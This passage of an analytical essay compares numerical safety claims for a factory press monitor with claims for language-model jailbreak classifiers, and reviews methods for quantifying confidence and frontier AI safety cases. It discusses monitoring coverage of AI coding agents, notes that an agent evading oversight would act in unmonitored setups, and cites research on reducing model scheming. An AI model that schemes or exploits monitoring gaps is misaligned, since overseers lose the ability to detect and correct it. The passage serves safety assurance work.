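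A PFD claim is weakest at the translation in the second stage. Hawkins and colleagues concede that developers can measure a model's performance but generally not its safety. In Pai's sign example, the same miss rate per image was compatible with very different failure rates. Developers using AMLAS must find their own justification for the translation.

### Two claims written out

The test of 1,497 staged intrusions spends the press's whole target on one source of failure. A full claim has to divide the target between at least three:

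The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is at most the share of time the hardware is out of action, plus the share of intruders that are of an untested kind, plus the miss rate for the tested kinds.

With monthly proof tests, the hardware accounts for 0.0004 of the allowed failure probability. Suppose the assessor accepts that at most one real intruder in 2,000 is of an untested kind, and assumes that the monitor misses all of them. That uses another 0.0005 and leaves 0.0011 for intruders of the tested kinds. To support 0.0011 at 95% confidence, the monitor must detect 2,722 staged intrusions without a miss, which is about 17 working weeks of testing for one team.

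The table shows the complete claim beside one that a provider could make for a language-model classifier. The figures in the last column come from Anthropic's tests, but the company has not made this claim, and the conditions are only suggestions.

| | Press monitor | Language-model classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Failure measure | PFD of at most 0.002 for the complete function | At most one universal jailbreak per 580 hours of attack, and a separate miss rate for a published set of known attacks |
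| Confidence | 95% for the 0.0011; failure records and expert judgement for the other two terms | 95%, if discoveries come at a constant average rate |
| Demand | A person is inside the fence while the press can move, and the monitor must stop it before it can hurt them | An exchange in which the model would otherwise give dangerous help, as experts judge it by written criteria |
| Operating domain | This hall, a stated range of light, and the postures and clothing on the test list | The provider's own service, and attackers with the skill, tools and pay of those in the test |
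| False alarms | At most one needless stop in 1,000 hours | 0.05% of queries flagged in a month of live traffic |
| Version | Weights, threshold, camera and program | Weights and thresholds of all classifiers, the guarded model and the surrounding software |
| The claim ends when | Someone changes the version, the lighting, the workwear or the speed of the press, or the monitor misses a real intruder | Someone changes the version or finds a universal jailbreak, or six months pass |

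The press's false-alarm rate needs its own test. By the rule of three, 3,000 hours of ordinary operation without a needless stop would support a rate of at most one per 1,000 hours, with 95% confidence. At ten frames a second, those hours contain 108 million images, which a processor could check in 30 hours at 1,000 images a second. The supplier has to use the same threshold in this test as in the staged intrusions.

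One miss in service is enough to reject the press claim, because with the claimed PFD of 0.002 and one demand every two years, the chance of a miss within ten years is only about 1%. The classifier's claim also needs an expiry date, since attackers' methods improve even if the provider changes nothing.

### Can confidence in the argument be a number?

The 95% in the press claim accounts only for chance variation in the sample of staged intrusions. An assessor may also doubt the argument itself, for instance whether actors behave like real intruders. Since the 1990s, researchers have proposed ways to express such doubts as a number. Typically, someone rates each piece of evidence, and a formula combines the ratings into a measure of confidence in the top claim.

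Graydon and Holloway, at NASA's Langley Research Center, examined 12 of these techniques and found examples in which nine of them gave implausible results. In one example, an argument covers 21 hazards, and the evidence for one of them is terrible. The technique still rates the evidence for the top claim as 0.765 sufficient, on a scale from 0 to 1, and accepts the argument. If the analyst describes 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, the rating falls to 0.079, even though the system and the evidence are the same. With another technique, lowering confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 99.9% to 0.1% reduced confidence in the system's safety only from 90% to 86%.

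Graydon and Holloway also found hardly any evidence that the techniques for calculating confidence work. One team had run an experiment with 31 master's students, and another had asked 21 safety experts for their opinions. Graydon and Holloway want anyone who proposes a technique to show that different analysts reach similar results with it, and that systems with high calculated confidence have fewer accidents.

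Bloomfield and Rushby reply in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) that the techniques fail because they use numbers to find faults in logic. In their own method, Assurance 2.0, assessors first check that each claim follows from the claims below it. Critics also search for "defeaters", reasons why the argument might be wrong. No one calculates confidence in the argument until the developers have dealt with these. An assessor would therefore reject the argument with 21 hazards before calculating any confidence in it.

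This answers the example, but people have to catch the serious faults, and their judgement that a claim is true remains subjective. The calculation is then useful for smaller tasks, such as finding the weakest claim in a sound argument or comparing two ways of spending the assurance budget.

Bloomfield and Rushby have also given up general use of their two earlier formulas, one of which multiplied the confidences in all the parts, while the other added up the doubts, as in the earlier calculation for an updated monitor. An assessor who is 95% sure of each of the three terms in the press's PFD might therefore be only 85% sure that all three hold. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) tests both formulas on part of a safety case for a language model, the claim that its developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled cyberattack and take the model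 offline within seven days. With illustrative confidences of 60%, 80% and 90% in the three main steps, and further doubts about the reasoning, multiplication gave 20% confidence in the claim and adding up the doubts gave zero. To reach 95%, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven components, and a complete safety case has many more components than that.

These formulas also give more thorough arguments lower confidence, because every extra step with any doubt lowers the result. In the new method, the formula depends on why a claim has several parts. Confidence can rise if two different kinds of evidence address the same doubt, while parts that cover separate circumstances are averaged. Graydon and Holloway had already criticised averages. Two parts with 95% and 50% confidence average 72.5%, but splitting the 95% part into ten, each still at 95%, raises the average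 to 90.9%.

Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived, because a tenth of a test campaign would justify less confidence than the whole. But a supplier could list upright intruders in ten jacket colours as ten separate kinds, each with good evidence, and list kneeling intruders as only one. The assessor could prevent this by weighting each kind by its share of real intrusions, which Bloomfield and Rushby's formula allows.

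Another of their formulas is more useful for the press. If an assessor gives probability P to the argument being right, then

average PFD = P × (PFD if the argument is right) + (1 − P) × (PFD if it is wrong).

Suppose P = 95%, and the PFD is 0.002 if the argument is right and 0.1 if it is wrong. The average PFD is then 0.0069, more than three times the target of 0.002. The 5% chance that the argument is wrong contributes 0.005 by itself, so no number of further staged intrusions could bring the average down to the target. If the PFD in the bad case is only 0.02, that chance contributes 0.001, and more testing could be enough. Both figures for the bad case are guesses, but the comparison is a reason for the assessor to find out how bad the monitor could be before paying actors to stage more intrusions.

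Barrett and colleagues suggest having several language models play the part of experts and estimate such probabilities, because others can then reproduce the result. Reproducibility is a weak reason to use this method when models share so many errors. As Graydon and Holloway point out, a method that always reports "medium confidence" is also reproducible. Barrett and colleagues make a better suggestion, which is to bring in outsiders to find faults. In one review of a missile defence system, outside evaluators discovered a risk of accidental launch, partly because they had no wish to confirm that the system was safe.

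### What AI developers state about their safeguards

Twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks, policies that describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate. Many thresholds use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, like a requirement for an "acceptable" PFD that doesn't give a number such as 0.002.

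Most of the companies also say that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, or will take them "as appropriate". California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, but a violation is hard to prove when the wording is this vague. Stelling and colleagues scored the companies' documents, not their actions, and they accept that a young field will score low and may need some discretion. But a company that adopted the best practice already in use for each criterion would score 54%, so missing science does not fully explain the low scores.

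Rates appear mostly in research papers and system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models. Anthropic gives refusal rates and counts of successful attacks for its classifiers. OpenAI has compared predicted and observed rates of misbehaviour. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, in which a training method reduced scheming (covertly pursuing other goals) from over 10% to under 1%. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits, and discusses the weaknesses of each. None of these gives an upper bound, with a confidence level, on the share of real dangerous requests or actions that get past the safeguards.

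A monitor's miss rate also leaves out demands that never reach the monitor. These count as missed detections in the overall PFD, so they raise it in the same way as demands of an untested kind.

SecurityBrief New Zealand reported in March 2026 that less than 0.1% of the traffic from OpenAI's internal coding agents was outside the company's monitoring, mainly in custom-built or local setups. If dangerous actions were spread evenly over the traffic, this gap would add at most 0.001 to the PFD. But if 5% of them happened in the unmonitored setups, the overall PFD would be at least 0.05, however good the monitor was. An agent that wanted to avoid the monitor would act in those setups. Developers should therefore estimate coverage as a share of demands, not of traffic.

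OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with several layers, from probes of a model's internal activations to automated investigations and human responders. The company tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and it also audits current internal traffic. The audits matter because recorded incidents include only those that somebody already noticed.

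### The dispute over frontier safety cases

AI researchers have sketched safety cases for advanced models since 2024. Feakins and colleagues support the idea but argue that these sketches leave out much of the method they borrow from established industries. In those industries, engineers begin the safety case when development begins and maintain it until the system is retired. Their main complaint is that most of the AI versions start too late, arguing only that a finished model is safe to release because tests did not find dangerous behaviour. An aircraft, for example, is safe because engineers reduced risks throughout its design, and test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence.

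The timing would also matter for the press. Engineers who think of the kneeling fitters before mounting the cameras can move a camera or add a mat. If they start the argument after training, they may only be able to retrain the model or restrict its use.

Feakins and colleagues also object to how some of the arguments are built. One template for cyberattack risks links evidence directly to the claim that a model poses no risk of novel attacks, without explaining why the evidence is enough. They want developers to keep a hazard log and name the person who accepts the remaining risk. That person would have to show that reducing the risk further would cost grossly more than it was worth.

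Developers have good reasons for their approach. They discover many of a model's abilities only by testing it after training, and release exposes far more people to the risk. There is no industry standard for which hazards to include, as Feakins and colleagues acknowledge. Clymer and colleagues, whose framework is one of the main targets of criticism, wrote that it could be adapted to decisions about whether to continue training. Developers have also begun to describe more of a model's life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, covers containment during research, monitoring of internal use, safeguards after release and incident response, though listing these measures does not show that they are sufficient.

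The criticism of timing is right, but correcting it would not produce a failure rate. Feakins and colleagues give a worked example that covers models that hide their aims and models that help with weapons. Its top claim is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and it gives no probability for this. They expect many quantitative methods to struggle with such systems. They suggest that the industry develop something like safety integrity levels, but if these only graded the rigour of the work, they would have the same weakness as systematic capability.

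### When a number helps

Bloomfield and Rushby use historical examples to warn about both verbal and numerical estimates. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, American officials heard that the plan had a "fair chance" and interpreted the phrase differently. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, engineers were seriously worried about seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk.

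For the press, requiring a probability of failure on demand (PFD) improves the decision. A supplier who has to support a PFD of 0.002 cannot stop testing after 50 staged intrusions, and the owner can see that a quarter of the target depends on a judgement about untested kinds of intruder. Requiring a PFD from the provider of a language-model classifier would probably make decisions worse. The provider could meet the requirement by testing with easy attacks, and a regulator might mistake the result for a property of the classifier.

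A provider that reports a percentage can still publish how many attacks it tried, who made them, how many succeeded and what share of traffic the monitor covers. Ziosi and colleagues likewise separate problems that have no agreed scientific answer from those that have an agreed answer nobody has yet put into practice.

False precision is most likely when someone merges measurements with opinions. If an assessor multiplied the 95% from the staged intrusions by a panel's 90% confidence in the argument, the result would be 85.5%, and no reader could tell how much of it came from 2,722 trials. If the terms are listed separately, a reader who disagrees with one can change it and redo the sum. For example, if one intruder in 500 is of an untested kind, instead of one in 2,000, the PFD could be as high as 0.0035.
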